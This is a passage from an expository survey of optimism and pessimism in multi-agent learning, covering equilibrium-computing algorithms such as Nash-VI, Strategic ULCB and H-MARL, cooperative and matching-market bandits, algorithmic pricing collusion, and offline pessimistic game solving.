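- **Take turns.** In games like Go, only one player acts at each step, so an equilibrium in each state is just the best action of that player. VI-ULCB then runs in polynomial time, and its bound contains A + B instead of AB, where A and B are now the numbers of actions of the two players.

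Liu and colleagues replace the Nash equilibrium in each state with a coarse correlated equilibrium. A shared random signal picks a joint action, and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the signal and always play one action. In the plug-standards example, the firms could toss a coin and both choose A on heads and B on tails. Each firm then earns 1.5 on average, whereas the first firm would earn only 1 if it always chose A while the other firm followed the coin. Finding such an equilibrium means solving a linear program with one variable per joint action and one constraint per action of each player.

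In a two-player zero-sum game, the players need the shared signal only while they learn. If they follow a coarse correlated equilibrium, their separate action frequencies together form a Nash equilibrium, so afterwards each can play without the signal.

The resulting algorithm, Nash-VI, also has a second bonus, a small multiple of 1/H times the expected width of the bounds on the next state's value, so it is large when the future is uncertain. This bonus allows the main bonus to shrink by a factor of √S, and because of the factor 1/H, it widens the final bounds by only a constant factor over the whole episode.

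The table shows how many episodes different algorithms need for a Nash gap of ε, up to constants and logarithms and for small ε:

| Algorithm | What it solves in each state | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| VI-ULCB | Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game | H⁴S²AB/ε² |
| Nash-VI | Coarse correlated equilibrium | H³SAB/ε² |
| Nash V-learning | No game, since it builds no model | H⁶S(A + B)/ε² |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | | H³S(A + B)/ε² |

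With ten actions per player and ten steps, the bound for Nash-VI is 200 times lower than the bound for Nash V-learning. Nash V-learning has the better bound only when each player has many more than H³ actions. Its output is also awkward to use because it is a nested mixture of strategies that depends on the history of play.

### The price of many players

In Multi-Nash-VI, the product AB becomes A₁A₂⋯Aₘ. The learner keeps an interval for every joint action, so it needs observations of each one. Ten players with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions, and observing each even once in a single state is impractical for most applications.

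Learners that don't model the joint actions can avoid this growth. *Efficient Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Optimistic Equilibrium Computation* (Sessa, Kamgarpour and Krause, 2022) cites a decentralised method by Mao and Başar that needs only about H⁶S · max Aᵢ/ε² episodes, where max Aᵢ is the largest number of actions any one player has. For ten players with five actions each, the factor for actions falls from 9.8 million to 5, although the power of H is higher.

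Multi-Nash-VI can compute a Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium in each state. Its bound on the number of episodes is the same for all three, but only the two correlated kinds take polynomial time to compute. If the players use a correlated kind in a game that is general-sum or has more than two players, they need the shared signal permanently, because their separate strategies may not form an equilibrium.

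### Models that generalise

Counting visits doesn't work when states are positions and speeds of cars, because the same state hardly ever occurs twice. H-MARL, the algorithm of Sessa and colleagues, instead learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and all the players' actions. The model can be a Gaussian process or an ensemble of neural networks, as long as its error margins are valid. H-MARL computes each player's value as if the next state were the one within these margins that is best for that player. The players then play a coarse correlated equilibrium of the game with these optimistic values, and the new data improve the model. A central learner trains all the players, but afterwards each can act on its own observations.

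Sessa and colleagues prove that the total gains the players could make by deviating grow more slowly than the number of rounds if the model generalises well enough. The constant in the bound contains N^(H/2), where N is the number of players and H is the number of steps. Their driving experiments have two players and 150 steps, which makes this factor about 4 × 10²². The bound is too large to be informative for experiments of this length, so the case for H-MARL rests on the experimental results.

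In these experiments, two self-driving cars share a simulated road with a car that behaves like a human driver, whose behaviour they have to learn. To approximate the best case, H-MARL samples five plausible next states at each step and keeps the one that gives the agent the highest reward. The alternatives are to use the average prediction, or to draw one plausible next state at random, as in Thompson sampling. The table shows how often the cars reached their goals, averaged over the whole learning period:

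| Method | Merging lanes | Crossing an intersection |
|---|---|---|
| H-MARL | 80.9% | 91.9% |
| Average prediction | 72.0% | 88.8% |
| Random draw | 69.9% | 87.4% |

After about 30 rounds, H-MARL did about as well as agents that knew the driver's behaviour from the start. The unknown driver isn't trying to make the cars fail, so optimism about the driver is less dangerous than optimism about an opponent. Sessa and colleagues judged the strategies by their average reward and did not measure how much an agent could gain by deviating. They expect equilibria in driving games to have high rewards, but equilibria don't have high rewards in every game, as the example with the lone defector shows.

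It is hard to get valid error margins from a large neural network. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivize without Bonus*, avoid them with an algorithm called VMG, which builds the optimism into the fitting of the model. In a two-player zero-sum game, each round goes as follows:

1. The learner computes an equilibrium of the current model.
2. It fits a new model to the data by least squares, but subtracts from the error a multiple α of what the players could gain in the new model by deviating from this equilibrium.
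3. Each player computes its best reply in the new model, and the learner observes one round of each best reply against the other player's equilibrium strategy.

In the old model nobody gains by deviating from the equilibrium, so step 2 favours models in which somebody does. If a deviation looks profitable only because of the bias, step 3 produces data against it. The weight α is of order √T while the number of observations grows like T, so the data eventually outweigh the bias. Both players also use the same imagined game, unlike in VI-ULCB, where both can expect to win the same round.

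If the payoffs are a linear function of d known features, the Nash gaps over T rounds add up to order d√T. For general-sum Markov games with N players and a similar linear model of the transitions, VMG finds a coarse correlated equilibrium after about Nd²H³/ε² episodes. These bounds don't explicitly depend on the number of joint actions, but d can grow with it. In an n×m game with unrelated payoffs, d is nm, so the bound is nm√T, while the Nash regret bound for UCB for matrix games grows like √(nmT).

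### Exploring before choosing an equilibrium

*Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He et al., 2025) uses optimistic Nash value iteration in games where each player has several goals. For example, the controllers of two neighbouring traffic lights may both have throughput and fairness between queues as goals. Once each player fixes a weight for each goal, the game becomes an ordinary general-sum Markov game. If no player can gain more than ε in this weighted game, no player can improve every one of its goals by more than ε.

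When the weights are known, the algorithm closely follows Multi-Nash-VI. After every episode it computes the largest difference between any player's upper and lower values in the first state, which Lin and colleagues call a certificate. It returns the strategy with the smallest certificate, along with that certificate as a limit on the strategy's Nash gap. The bound on the number of episodes is again of order H⁴S²A/ε², where A is the number of joint actions.

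When nobody knows the weights in advance, a learner that seeks high rewards may collect the wrong data. Lin and colleagues therefore start with a phase in which all the players receive the same artificial reward, which is high wherever the model is uncertain. In this phase, the algorithm picks the joint action with the highest total reward, because an arbitrary equilibrium can yield much less. For example, suppose the uncertainty reward is 0.1 if both players choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets 0. Picking the best joint action requires central control or a shared rule for breaking ties.

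After this phase, the learner can solve the estimated game for any weights without new data. In four simulated environments with two agents, this method had the smallest Nash gaps and the highest average utility. Its agents reached the states that mattered for other weights in 30% to 48% of the training episodes, compared with fewer than 0.05% for methods without the uncertainty rewards. When Lin and colleagues made these states easy to reach, the advantage disappeared.

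Liu and colleagues have a similar algorithm, VI-Zero, for exploring without rewards. They also prove that any such method needs at least order H²SAB/ε² episodes in zero-sum games, so the number of episodes must grow with AB, the product of the action counts.

Exploration of this kind would solve part of the problem in the opening example. The players would observe that a lone defector gets only 2, and the estimated game would have both equilibria. But a solver that returned mutual defection would still satisfy the guarantee, so the players also need a rule for choosing between equilibria.

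### States that no opponent would allow

A problem with VI-ULCB in zero-sum games is that both players can be optimistic about the same unknown state. Loftin, Saha and colleagues (2021) show in *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that the players may then cooperate to explore states that real opponents would never reach.

One of their examples is a zero-sum relative of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a lone defector wins 0.5 from the other player, mutual defection pays 0, and nobody has seen the payoff of mutual cooperation, which lies between −1 and 1. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if each player earns at least 0.5 from it, which is impossible because one player's gain is the other's loss. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of every plausible game. But VI-ULCB assigns each player a payoff of 1 for mutual cooperation.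 With these payoffs, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and the learner may spend rounds on it without learning anything useful.

In the earlier example, an overestimate removed a good equilibrium from the imagined game. Here, two overestimates add an equilibrium that can't exist.

The waste can be large when reaching the unknown payoff takes a long sequence of moves. In the decoy game of Loftin and colleagues, the first player chooses one of many tasks and wins if it completes the task. For all tasks but one, the second player can immediately end the game in a tie, so the first player only needs to learn the remaining task. An optimistic learner expects both players to win from every unsolved task, so the second player lets the first attempt all of them.

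Their remedy, Strategic ULCB, changes what each player assumes about its opponent:

1. **Exploring.** The row player solves the zero-sum game of upper bounds, and the column player solves the zero-sum game of lower bounds. Each is optimistic about the payoffs but assumes that the other player opposes it, as in UCB for matrix games.
2. **Looking back from later steps.** The upper value of a state is the value of its upper-bound game, so it never includes a reward that the opponent would prevent.
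3. **Final strategies.** The learner keeps a separate pair of strategies for use after training. The row player's comes from the lower-bound game and the column player's from the upper-bound game, so both are cautious.

The guarantee is for the final strategies, and for a one-step game it follows from the same idea as before. No one can earn more against the column player's final strategy than the value of the upper-bound game, and the row player's final strategy earns at least the value of the lower-bound game. The Nash gap is therefore at most the difference between these values. That difference is at most the expected width of the intervals under the exploring strategies, and every exploring round narrows those intervals.

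The exploring strategies may stay exploitable forever, because the learner can find the solution before it has explored the whole game. All the games that Strategic ULCB solves are zero-sum, so it needs only linear programs and avoids the hard computation in VI-ULCB.

Its regret bound has the same order as the bound for VI-ULCB. In the worst case every part of the game matters, and neither algorithm can skip anything. The difference appears in games with irrelevant parts. Loftin and colleagues tested decoy games in which each task is a 20×20 grid that the player can solve only by moving right 19 times in a row. Random moves would succeed about once in 500,000 attempts. They used 10, 30 and 50 decoy tasks:

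- The number of episodes that the optimistic algorithms needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of decoys.
- The strategic algorithms needed only slightly more episodes with 50 decoys than with 10.
- With 50 decoys, the strategic algorithms were still faster than the optimistic ones with 10.

To keep the comparison fair, the optimistic algorithms also used cautious final strategies. The decoy game was designed to show the problem, so its results probably overstate the benefit in ordinary games. But the strategic algorithms also learned faster in random games where players take turns for five or six moves and no state is irrelevant by design. A player can often rule out a branch before learning all its payoffs, much as chess programs skip moves with a known refutation.

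Loftin and colleagues prove that Strategic ULCB never explores with an implausible strategy, but the proof covers only games without random transitions, and all their test games were small. The method also depends on the game being zero-sum, where one player always has a reason to block a state that the other wants to reach. In general-sum games, a state that both players must cooperate to reach may hold the best outcome for both, and skipping it could be a worse mistake than exploring it needlessly.

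## When each player acts on its own best-case game

The learners in the last section solved the same imagined game, either because a central controller trained them or because they applied one algorithm to the same data. Without shared data, each player has its own confidence set and its own best-case game, and the solutions of two such games may be incompatible.

Suppose two colleagues eat lunch every day in either the north or the south canteen and can't message each other. Meeting in the north is worth 0.60 to each of them on average, meeting in the south 0.58, and eating alone 0.10. Each sees where the other went, but knows only their own enjoyment, which varies evenly by up to 0.05 around the average. They begin by trying all four combinations once. After that, each finds the combination with the highest upper bound and plays their own half of it, trusting the other to do the same. These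 are their first samples:

| | Both north | Both south |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague 1 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Colleague 2 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Every combination has one observation, so they all get the same bonus and the colleagues' choices depend only on the averages. Colleague 1 goes north, colleague 2 goes south, and both eat alone. This adds an observation to a combination that both already rated poorly. The other upper bounds keep their order, so the same thing happens every day after that. Over 1,000 lunches, each colleague loses about 500. With these payoffs, the colleagues disagree in this way after their first samples about 44% of the time, and disagreements can also arise later.

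The colleagues miss each other because they don't coordinate their choices. Their confidence sets are correct, since every true payoff lies inside both colleagues' intervals. Making better use of what they see would not be enough. If each went where the other had gone the day before, they would swap canteens and miss each other again. A simple rule such as "colleague 2 follows colleague 1" would solve the problem.

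### Teams with missing information

In *Online Learning for Cooperative Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits*, Chang, Jafarnia-Jahromi and Jain (2021) find that optimism can still work when teammates don't see one another's actions, as long as all players receive the same reward.

The mUCB algorithm handles this case. Before the game, the players agree on an order in which to try every combination of actions once, so each player knows which combination produced each of the first rewards. From then on they have identical data, compute identical upper bounds and break ties by an agreed rule. Each player can therefore work out what the others did without seeing it.

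For every combination that is worse than the best by Δ, the bound on each player's regret contains a term of about 3Δ + 11.7 log T / Δ. Suppose the two colleagues received the same number after each lunch. Over 100,000 lunches, eating alone would add at most about 540 to each colleague's regret, and choosing the south canteen at most 2,000. If they missed each other every day, each would have a regret of 50,000.

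Private rewards break the scheme, even if everyone can see all the actions. Chang and colleagues prove this with a 2×2 game that works like the canteens, where the players can get stuck on a combination that loses 0.6 a round. (The printed proof requires only one of the players to misjudge the best combination, but the argument needs both to do so.)

For teams with private rewards, with or without visible actions, they propose mDSEE:

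1. The players try every combination several times, following a timetable they agreed on beforehand.
2. Each player finds the combination with the highest average in its own data and plays its half of it.
3. When the round number reaches the next power of two, they explore again, with more trials than before.

Everyone knows from the timetable which combination each reward belongs to, and repeated exploration makes the private averages converge. The chance that the two colleagues prefer different canteens falls from 44% to about 11% with ten samples of each combination, and to about 0.05% with fifty. If the number of trials per combination rises by one in each exploration phase, regret grows like log² T. The method uses no optimism and works because the players agree on when to explore.

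Optimism can work again if the players have another way to share what they know. In *Optimal Cooperative Multiplayer Learning Bandits with Noisy Rewards and No Communication* (2023), the players go through the combinations in a fixed order. If a player's confidence intervals rule out the next combination, it declines to play its part, and the others see this and understand that the combination has been ruled out. *Multiplayer Information Asymmetric Contextual Bandits* (2025) extends the problem to rewards that depend on observed circumstances. It handles unseen actions and private rewards as separate cases, using a slightly modified version of LinUCB.

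### Employers and workers on a platform

In a matching market, players compete for partners. *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets* (Liu, Mania and Jordan, 2019) uses online labour platforms as an example. Each employer has a stream of similar tasks and learns from experience how well each worker does them. Each worker can take only one task at a time and knows which employers they prefer.

In every round, each employer ranks the workers by their upper confidence bounds and sends the ranking to the platform, which runs the Gale–Shapley algorithm. Every employer proposes to its top-ranked worker. A worker with several proposals tentatively keeps the best and rejects the others, and the rejected employers propose to the next worker on their lists. The result is a stable matching, in which no employer and worker both prefer each other to their current partners.

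A market can have several stable matchings, so an employer's regret can be measured against the best worker it gets in any of them or against the worst. Liu and colleagues prove that every employer's regret against the worst one grows only like log T. The proof uses the fact that in any unstable matching, some employer has a worker it overrates when it could have had a better one. Each such round gives the employer data on the overrated worker, as in the slot-machine problem. With three employers, three workers and payoffs that differ by at least 0.2, the bound is about 37,500 bad rounds in a million.

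Against the better benchmark, regret can grow in proportion to T. Liu and colleagues give this example, in which the lists run from most to least preferred:

| Employer | Prefers | Worker | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | 2, 3, 1 |
| 2 | B, A, C | B | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | C, A, B | C | 3, 1, 2 |

With correct rankings, every employer gets its favourite worker. Now suppose employer 3 overrates worker A and puts A ahead of C:

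1. Employers 1 and 3 both propose to A, who keeps employer 3.
2. Employer 1 moves on to B, who drops employer 2 in its favour.
3. Employer 2 moves on to A, who drops employer 3 in its favour.
4. Employer 3 moves on to C, its true favourite.

Employers 1 and 2 end up with their second choices, while employer 3 loses nothing. As long as the other two submit correct rankings, employer 3 never works with A, so its upper bound for A never falls. The mistake is also hard to avoid, because the bonus for the unobserved A keeps rising until A ranks above C.

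Optimism itself causes the failure here, because it corrects an overestimate only if the learner gets what it asks for. The platform keeps rejecting employer 3, whose uncorrected overestimate harms other employers.

Liu and colleagues show that exploring first avoids this. The platform assigns every employer to every worker equally often, then computes one matching from the employers' averages and keeps it. Regret against the better benchmark then grows only like log T. But the method requires the length of the game and the smallest relevant payoff gap in the market as inputs. For a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, each employer needs about 1,030 rounds with each worker.

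An employer with clear preferences can also have large regret because another employer finds two workers hard to tell apart. Suppose both workers prefer employer 1, which finds them almost equally good. If employer 1 picks the wrong one after exploring, employer 2 is left with a worker who may be much worse for it than the other.

An employer might also submit false rankings to profit from the others' mistakes. Liu and colleagues prove that if all the others rank by upper bounds, an employer can't use false rankings to gain more than order log T above its best stable match. If there are several stable matchings, it is still open whether an employer can use false rankings to do much better than its worst one.

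### Sellers that price as if alone

In a market, customers can suffer when sellers coordinate by accident. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulate two sellers who each run UCB over 91 possible prices between 0.10 and 1.00. Each seller sees only its own profit, with noise added, and treats each price as a slot machine with a fixed average payout. Both sellers are thus the naive learner that lost to the best responder in the simulations of O'Donoghue and colleagues.

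If a seller charges p and its rival charges q, the seller sells 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6q units, which cost nothing to produce. At the competitive price of 0.40, neither seller gains by deviating alone, and each earns 0.144 a round. A single owner of both products would charge 0.80 and earn 0.192 on each. If both sellers charge 0.80, either could earn 0.256 by cutting its price to about 0.53, so 0.80 is not an equilibrium of a single round.

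Hansen and colleagues ran the sellers for two million rounds, 500 times for each noise level. The signal-to-noise ratio is the inverse of the largest possible error in the profit that a seller sees, so at a ratio of 10 the error is at most 0.1. The table shows median prices at the end:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | 1/10 | 1/2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rival sellers | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
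| One owner of both products | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Runs in which the rivals' prices were within 0.01 | 3% | 7% | 25% | 54% | 69% |

The rivals price near the competitive level when noise is high, but close to the monopoly price when it is low, even though neither knows what the other charges.

This happens because their experiments become correlated. In an online appendix to *Algorithmic Collusion*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) explain the effect with sellers who fit a line through their own prices and sales. If the rival's price always moves with the seller's own, raising the price by 0.10 reduces sales by only 0.03, because fewer customers leave when the rival's price rises too. The seller concludes that customers hardly mind high prices and calculates that its best price is 0.80. If the two prices are unrelated, the same increase reduces sales by 0.09, and both sellers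 settle at 0.40 even though their models leave out the rival.

It remains to explain why two independent UCB learners would move together. Hansen and colleagues prove that they do when there are two prices and no noise. With the prices 0.80 and 0.40 and the demand above, a seller's profits are:

| | Rival charges 0.80 | Rival charges 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 0.80 | 0.192 | 0 |
| Seller charges 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.144 |

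The low price earns more whatever the rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In the first two rounds, each seller tries both prices once, in random order. If the orders differ, each seller earns 0 from the high price and 0.24 from the low one. The sellers then have identical data, and UCB is deterministic, so they charge the same price in every later round. In round 3 they both choose the low price and each earn 0.144. In round 4 they both try the high price again, because it has the larger bonus, and each earn 0.192.

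As the sellers continue in step, the average for the high price rises towards 0.192 and the average for the low price falls towards 0.144. Both therefore charge the high price in all but about 11,000 of two million rounds, according to the UCB formula. A seller who cut its price alone would earn 0.24, but neither finds this out because they always cut together.

Noise gives the sellers different data, so they experiment at different times. Each then learns that the low price does better whatever the rival charges. Once both charge the low price, a seller who tries the high price alone earns 0 and returns to the low price. Noise that grows over time keeps the median price between 0.44 and 0.53 at every level that Hansen and colleagues tested. They leave open how much noise is enough to prevent high prices.

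The high prices require sellers to ignore the rival's price and to run experiments that are predictable from their data. Hansen and colleagues also tested ε-greedy sellers, who usually charge the price with the best average so far but pick a random price in 1% of rounds. These sellers ignore the rival too, yet their median price stays at 0.41 or 0.42 at all noise levels, because their random experiments are independent. Optimism makes experiments predictable from the data, so two sellers with similar data run the same experiments.

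Price data for 830 products on Amazon provide some indirect evidence from real markets. The correlation between the top two sellers' prices was often near 0 or near 1. It was higher for products with the steadiest demand, and the top two sellers of those products also charged more relative to other sellers. Hansen and colleagues do not attribute this to UCB because they could not see which algorithms the sellers used.

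### Replications and the dispute over collusion

*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) generalises the two-price theorem. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma without noise, two copies of any deterministic bandit algorithm in the UCB family end up charging the high price. Algorithms that never stop randomising, such as ε-greedy with a fixed rate, never end up charging the high price in the long run. Algorithms whose randomness fades sometimes do, depending on how the early rounds turn out. Making UCB break ties at random may not prevent high prices.

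The effect looks fragile outside such symmetric pairs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2024) tested UCB, Exp3, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling under several models of demand. UCB produced high prices only when all sellers ran the same version, and the effect was much weaker with more than three sellers. When different algorithms competed, prices quickly fell to the equilibrium level.

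The timing of price updates also affects the outcome. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) studies sellers that use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each price. When the sellers never update their prices at the same time, they end up close to the competitive outcome, because one can change its price while the other's stays fixed. Hansen and colleagues had left open what would happen with such timing, though they studied a different algorithm.

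Two papers on sellers who fit demand curves that leave out the rival's price seem to disagree. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) let the sellers experiment at the start and then always charge the price that looks best. If the sellers start with similar prices on the same side of the competitive price, they all adjust in the same direction. Their prices become correlated even though they experimented independently, and can reach the monopoly level. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) find that prices converge to the competitive level if the sellers keep experimenting at a steady rate.

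The results are compatible, because the sellers that Baek and colleagues study stop experimenting. Wu and Zeevi also find that prices can settle almost anywhere if sellers cut back on experiments too quickly. In one simulated market, they ran the same settings three times, and one run ended near the competitive price, another near the collusive price and the third near neither.

Wu and Zeevi then let each seller decide whether to include rivals' prices in its model. Sellers who do so reach the competitive outcome without constant experiments, and they earn strictly more than sellers who don't, whatever their rivals choose. This makes it doubtful that such high prices would last among sellers who can observe each other's prices. However, *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) gives examples with correlated experiments in which seeing a rival's price raises a seller's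 revenue and others in which it lowers it.

Whether any of this is collusion depends on the definition. Bichler and colleagues quote the economist Joseph Harrington, who defines collusion as strategies that reward a firm for keeping prices high and punish it for cutting them. They contrast this with the view of Abada and colleagues that high prices hurt consumers, whatever strategies produce them. UCB sellers who ignore each other can't punish a price cut they don't see, so they don't collude in Harrington's sense. But in Abada and colleagues' view, customers who pay 0.75 instead of 0.40 are still harmed.

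American law is closer to Harrington's view. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), high prices set by algorithms that never communicate are generally lawful, and the algorithmic pricing cases in US courts so far have involved agreements. In one, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to apply them. Douglas and colleagues note that much of the evidence courts use to infer an agreement, such as signs of communication or actions against a firm's own interest, is missing when each firm runs a standard learning algorithm. Hansen and colleagues raise a harder case, in which firms know the effect and deliberately choose a model that ignores rivals.

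### Turning a learner's experiments against it

A rival can also create the correlation deliberately. Hansen and colleagues tested a seller that copies the UCB seller's price in the same round. The median price was between 0.65 and 0.80, almost the same as for a single owner of both products. Prices stayed above the competitive level even at the highest noise level, because copying keeps the two prices together whatever the data. The UCB seller benefits as long as the copying continues. But if the rival cuts its price to 0.53, it earns 0.256 a round while the UCB seller's profit at 0.80 falls to 0.064. It would take many bad rounds to outweigh the UCB seller's long record of good profits near 0.80.

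Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026), in *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, analyse an opponent that harms the learner from the start. Their learner follows gradients and uses no confidence bounds. In each round it shifts its action slightly in a random direction and uses the observed cost to estimate which direction lowers the cost. The opponent receives a noisy signal of this shift and adds a multiple of the signal to its own action. The learner then attributes the effect of the opponent's move to its own move, as the sellers do when their prices move together, and the players converge to a different outcome.

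In a simulated game where two players divide their demand between two shared resources, the opponent received the signal in only 75% of rounds. It still lowered its long-run cost from −8.11 to about −9.26, while the learner's cost rose by about 0.8. The learner could protect itself by drawing a new random shift after the leak, or by secretly flipping the shift's sign half the time. Both defences brought simulated play back near the ordinary equilibrium, but they require private randomness, which a UCB learner lacks if it always plays the action with the highest upper bound.

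## When to act on the worst-case game instead

In a zero-sum game, an opponent can exploit an optimistic mistake only by playing the column that reveals it, so a learner that keeps updating its estimates can't lose much to the mistake. But suppose a company has to write a monitoring policy from last year's logs and then follow it unchanged. If the policy overrates an option that the logs barely cover, an intruder can exploit the error every night, because nobody updates the estimate.

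Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, construct two games to show how much can depend on one missing entry:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row 2 | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The data give exact payoffs for three of the four action pairs and nothing for row 2 against column 1, where the payoff is 0 in one possible game and 1 in the other. If the payoff is 0, both players should play their first action, and the value is 0.25. If it is 1, both should play their second action, and the value is 0.75. A learner can't tell the games apart from more data of the same kind. For any pair of strategies it returns, the players' possible gains from deviating add up to at least 0.25 in one of the two games.

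A learner playing the rows plays row 2 if it assumes the unknown payoff is the highest possible. If the true payoff is 0, the opponent plays column 1, and the learner earns 0 instead of 0.25. In repeated play the learner would see that 0 once and change to row 1, but with fixed data it keeps earning 0. If the learner instead assumes the lowest possible payoff, it plays row 1 and earns at least 0.25 in either game.

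Caution can also lead to a large shortfall. If the missing payoff is 1, row 1 guarantees 0.5 less than the value, twice the optimist's shortfall in the other game. Playing each row half the time would limit the shortfall to 0.125 in both games. So acting on lower bounds is not always the best response to missing data. The argument for it is that it does well whenever the data cover a certain limited set of pairs.

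### Lower bounds and the data they need

In the offline version of the problem, both players choose their strategies as Strategic ULCB does after training. The row player plays an optimal strategy for the matrix of lower bounds, L, and the column player plays one for the matrix of upper bounds.

Proving the row player's guarantee for a one-step game takes three steps. As before, suppose every true payoff lies inside its interval, and let p* be the row player's equilibrium strategy in the true game A.

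1. The true payoffs are at least as high as the lower bounds, so the learner's strategy earns at least v(L) against any opponent.
2. The learner could have chosen p* in the game L, so v(L) is at least what p* earns there against its worst column.
3. In the true game, p* earns at least v(A) against that column. Under the lower bounds it earns less, but the difference is at most the average width of the intervals for the pairs that occur.

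The shortfall is therefore at most the average width of the intervals in one column, weighted by how often p* plays each row. Uncertainty about rows that p* never plays doesn't affect this bound. An optimistic learner's shortfall depends instead on the widths of the intervals for the row-column pairs its own strategy plays, and with fixed data these never narrow. The learner may have chosen those pairs because it has little data on them. For example, if one row has earned 0.6 against every column in thousands of rounds and nine other rows have no data, the optimistic learner plays one of the nine.

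Finding strategies for both players requires data that cover p* against every column and the column player's equilibrium strategy against every row. Cui and Du call this condition unilateral concentration. In a 10×10 game whose equilibrium is a single pair of actions, it requires data on one row and one column, or 19 of the 100 entries. In rock-paper-scissors it requires all nine entries, since the equilibrium uses every action.

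For a single decision maker, data on the optimal actions are enough, but in a game, data on the equilibrium pair alone don't show whether a player would gain by leaving it. The missing pair in the 2×2 example is a one-sided deviation from the equilibrium in both games, and Cui and Du use the example to prove that no weaker condition on the data is enough for all games. In *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022) worked on the same problem at the same time, for games with too many states to count separately. They also use pessimistic estimates for both players and prove a lower bound that nearly matches their guarantee.

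For games with several steps, Cui and Du's algorithm works backwards from the last step, as the optimistic ones do, but subtracts the bonus for the row player and adds it for the column player. With n recorded episodes of H steps, the players' possible gains add up to at most order

√(C\*SABH³/n),

where S is the number of states, and A and B are the numbers of actions. C\* measures how badly the data match what the learner needs. It is the largest ratio between the probability that a one-sided deviation from equilibrium reaches some situation and the probability that the recorded play reached it.

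In the one-step 10×10 game, C\* is 100 if the data are spread evenly over the table and 19 if they are spread evenly over the 19 entries that matter. The bound is probably loose. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it requires 10,000/ε² evenly spread observations to bring the gains down to ε, whereas a separate analysis of the same algorithm for data that cover everything requires only 100/ε². It is not known whether the factor AB is necessary in general, but Cui and Du remove it for games where players take turns.

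### Hypotheses that leave something open

UCB for matrix games already combines optimism and pessimism, since the learner assumes the highest plausible payoffs and then prepares for the reply that would hurt it most. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) extends this combination to problems that need not have an opponent.

One example is a city that sets its traffic light timings every day. Residents of one neighbourhood make a steady total number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. No setting has a fixed average payout, so the slot-machine model is wrong. The city can still learn the total and prepare for the worst split.

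The formal setting has these parts:

- **Arms and outcomes.** The learner picks an arm in each round and sees an outcome, which determines the reward.
- **Hypotheses.** A hypothesis gives every arm a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. Nature, meaning whatever produces the outcomes, may use any distribution in the set and may change it from round to round in response to the history.
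- **Values.** An arm is worth the lowest expected reward that its credal set allows. The value of a hypothesis is the worth of its best arm.
- **Regret.** This is T times the value of the true hypothesis, minus the learner's expected total reward when nature behaves as badly as the hypothesis permits.

Suppose you know only that between 40% and 60% of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are black. A bet that pays $100 on red is worth $40 in the worst case, and so is the same bet on black.

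Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data and repeats this cycle:

1. It picks the hypothesis with the highest value and plays that hypothesis's best arm.
2. It keeps playing the arm until the average outcome is precise enough to rule out a substantial part of the set.
3. It removes the hypotheses that are too far from allowing this average, and starts again.

The average outcome is informative even though nature can change its behaviour, because any mixture of distributions from a convex credal set stays in the set. If the arm earns at least what the chosen hypothesis guarantees, the learner has no regret in that cycle, even if the hypothesis is false. If the arm earns clearly less, the average outcome lies outside the credal set, which is evidence against the hypothesis.

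Kosoy proves a regret bound of order √T, up to logarithms, when every credal set consists of the distributions whose average outcome satisfies certain linear equations. The bound depends on the number of unknown parameters, the number of equations and two geometric quantities, but not on the number of arms. One of the geometric quantities is small when a credal set barely touches the edge of the possible outcomes, because a slight change in the hypothesis can then change the allowed outcomes a lot.

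How fast regret grows can depend on whether the hypotheses fix equations or only inequalities. In one family of problems, the hypotheses come arbitrarily close to fixing only an inequality, and the regret is at least of order T^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the dimension of the problem. With D = 11, that is T^0.8.

### An unknown game as an imprecise bandit

A zero-sum game with informed feedback fits this setting. The arms are the learner's mixed strategies, so there are infinitely many. Each outcome consists of the opponent's column, the learner's row and the reward. Each hypothesis is a payoff matrix, which fixes the average reward for each row and column pair. The learner's strategy fixes how often each row occurs. Nothing restricts the opponent's choice of columns, so the credal set covers every way the opponent could play.

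The worst case for a mixed strategy is the column against which it earns least. The value of a hypothesis is the value of the game it describes, and the best-case game is the hypothesis with the highest value. Regret here means Nash regret.

The general theory gives a much looser bound in this special case. For an n×m game, Kosoy's bound grows like (nm)^2.5 · √T, while the bound for UCB for matrix games grows like √(nmT). In a 10×10 game, Kosoy's bound is 10,000 times larger, before constants and logarithms.

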